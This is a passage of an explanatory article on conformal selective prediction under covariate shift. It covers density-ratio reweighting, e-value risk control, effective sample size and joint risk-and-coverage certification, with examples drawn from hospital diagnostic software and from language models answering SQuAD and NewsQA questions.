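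Separate guarantees for each class need larger pilots. The nine-event rule guarantees 90% label coverage only on average over calibration samples, whereas Han and colleagues want 95% confidence that every class reaches 90% at this hospital. Their formula requires at least

$$\frac{\ln(0.05/2K)}{\ln 0.9}$$

labelled cases of each of $K$ classes before it allows a finite threshold. That is 42 per class with two classes. At a prevalence of 5%, a hospital would have to follow about 840 patients to find 42 with the disease. For software with 102 classes, such as the brain-tumour program, the minimum is 79 per class, or more than 8,000 in all.

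### Reweighting the source labels

A hospital without its own labels can use the developer's labelled cases if it assumes covariate shift. It weights each case in proportion to $w(x)$, the *density ratio* or likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common such cases are at the new site than at the source.

The hospital can estimate a case's weight by training a classifier to tell its own cases from the source cases, using only the inputs. If the training data has equal numbers of cases from both sites, a case to which the classifier assigns a 75% probability of coming from the new site gets a weight of $0.75/0.25 = 3$.

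Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, built these weights into conformal prediction. The ordinary method takes a percentile of the calibration scores, each of which counts equally. In the weighted version, calibration case $i$ counts for

$$\frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_j w(x_j) + w(x)},$$

where $x$ is the new case. The new case has a share too, and because its true label is unknown, the method treats its score as the worst possible. Suppose 100 calibration cases have weights that sum to 100, and a new patient has a weight of 12. That patient's own share is 12/112, or 10.7%. For a label coverage of 90%, this exceeds the 10% that the method may leave out, so it has to output every class. In this way a patient of a kind that was rare at the source automatically gets no definite answer. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*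 (2024), the same construction handles prevalence shift, with weights that depend on the class instead of the input.

Weighted conformal prediction controls label coverage, which says little about the error rate among accepted cases. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, control the selective risk itself for a batch of cases from the new site. Their estimate at a given threshold is roughly

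$$\hat R = \frac{\text{weighted share of source cases that are accepted and wrong}}{\text{share of new-site cases that are accepted}}.$$

The numerator of the selective risk estimate requires labels from the source site, but the denominator requires only scores from the new site. In the example of the two clinics, 80% of photographs were easy at the first and 50% at the second, so easy cases have a weight of 0.625 and hard ones 2.5. Of 400 labelled photographs at the first clinic, the threshold accepts 288 easy ones, with about 5.8 errors, and 32 hard ones, with about 4.8. The weighted errors total 15.6, or 3.9% of 400. Dividing by the second clinic's coverage of 65% gives 6.0%, which is that clinic's true selective risk. The same calculation without weights gives 4.1%.

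To turn this estimate into a guarantee, Bai and Jin compute an *e-value* for each new case, a number $E \ge 0$ whose product with the case's unknown loss $L$ averages at most 1. A large $E$ is evidence that the loss is small. Suppose the system accepts a case only if $E \ge 1/\alpha$. Then $\alpha E$ is at least 1 for every accepted case, so its loss is at most $\alpha E L$, which averages at most $\alpha$. The generalized risk, which counts errors as a share of all cases, is therefore at most $\alpha$. To limit selective risk, a system that accepts $k$ of $m$ cases requires $E \ge m/(\alpha k)$ for each accepted case. By the same argument, the average loss per accepted case is then at most $\alpha$.

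The guarantee holds for samples of any size if the density ratios are known, but only asymptotically if they are estimated, as the estimates approach the true ratios. It applies to the average over many samples and batches, so the error in a single batch can exceed the limit. A batch with no accepted cases counts as having no errors.

Unequal weights reduce the information in the source labels. A common rule of thumb gives the *effective sample size*:

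$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

By this formula, the 400 photographs are equivalent to about 256. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) notes that this reduction makes label coverage more variable.

Worst-case guarantees can lose far more of the calibration data. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which one small group of inputs is 21 times more common at the new site and everything else is about as common as before. Under any bound that scales with the largest weight, the calibration set counts as if it were 21 times smaller. Taken at face value, these figures imply that the group is about 1 in 2,000 source cases and that the effective sample size is still about four fifths of the actual one, so the size of the loss depends heavily on the method.

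Reweighting can't replace labels for kinds of patient that are missing from the source site's data. It also fails if the same input has different label probabilities at the two sites. Adhikary and colleagues couldn't rule out such a difference, so they chose local labels over reweighting.

### Promising coverage and risk together

Software can keep selective risk low by answering almost no cases, so an operator with a fixed number of specialists also needs a guarantee that it will answer at least a certain share of them. Liu and colleagues study when a developer can certify both the risk and the share answered at a new site, using labelled source cases and unlabelled cases from the new site. Their procedure returns either a certified threshold or none.

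It relies on a convenient way to write the risk limit. Selective risk is at most $\alpha$ exactly when

$$E_{\text{source}}\big[w(x)\,g(x)\,(\ell - \alpha)\big] \le 0,$$

where $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. With a limit of 10%, each wrong answer adds 0.9 times its weight and each right answer subtracts 0.1 times its weight. If the weights are equal, every error needs nine right answers to balance it. The procedure then has four steps:

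1. Before seeing any data, divide the possible inputs into groups and choose a list of thresholds. Assume that the weight is the same for all inputs in a group.
2. Estimate each group's weight from part of the source cases and part of the new ones.
3. For each threshold, test the risk limit on the remaining source cases, with a margin for errors in the weights. Test the coverage on the remaining new cases, which takes neither labels nor weights.
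4. Among the thresholds that pass both tests, return the one with the highest guaranteed coverage. If none passes, refuse.

The allowed chance of error, 5% in the experiments, covers the weights and both tests at every threshold together, so the operator can pick the best threshold without further correction.

The number of cases needed depends on how close the promised coverage is to the highest coverage possible within the risk limit. If this distance is $s$, the required numbers of labelled source cases and unlabelled new cases both grow in proportion to $1/s^2$, so halving the distance requires four times as many of each. In a simulation, the required number of labelled cases grew at almost exactly this rate.

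Liu and colleagues then tried 1,024 simulated settings, with at least 1,000 repetitions of each. The procedure certified a threshold in 583 settings when given the true weights and in 8 when it had to estimate them. It never issued a false certificate. Simpler methods without the joint guarantee certified more thresholds than the estimated-weight version but were often wrong. One that treated its estimates as exact issued certificates in all 1,024 settings, and in 662 of them false certificates were significantly too frequent.

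Certification took far more data when the weights had to be estimated. In one setting, the version with known weights certified reliably with 16,384 cases, and the version with estimated weights needed 1,048,576, or 64 times as many. The two versions also differ in other details, so the weights may not account for the whole difference. Some restriction on the weights beyond an upper limit is unavoidable. Liu and colleagues prove that if a method is given only an upper limit, there are populations where the promise can be met with 25 percentage points of coverage to spare, yet the method fails to certify at least half the time, however much data it has.

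With local labels, a hospital needs far fewer cases to guarantee both selective risk and coverage. Suppose the software answers 80 of 100 local patients' cases, and the hospital labels those 80 and finds no errors. If the allowed 5% chance of failure is split evenly between the two guarantees, the binomial bounds put selective risk below 4.5% and coverage above 70%. A realistic pilot would be larger, because even with a true risk of 1%, the chance of no errors in 80 answers is only 45%. It would still need hundreds of patients rather than a million cases.

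Liu and colleagues also tested the procedure on real data, with SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, as the source and NewsQA, a set of questions about news stories, as the new site. The procedure was meant to guarantee that the model would answer at least 60% of the questions and get at most 10% of those answers wrong. It refused in all 1,000 runs for each of two language models, Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

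The procedure certified only 8 of 1,024 simulated settings, so its failure to certify a setting is weak evidence that a guarantee is impossible there. But Liu and colleagues also checked afterwards, using the correct answers for 4,212 news questions. At an error rate of 10%, Llama could answer about 5% of the questions and DeepSeek about 21%. Even at an error rate of 20%, DeepSeek could answer only 53%. The method that treated its estimates as exact had guaranteed 60% coverage for Llama in 99.9% of its runs, and about 28% of the answers it let through were wrong. More data of either kind couldn't have made the original guarantee safe. The operator would have needed a better model or a less demanding target.
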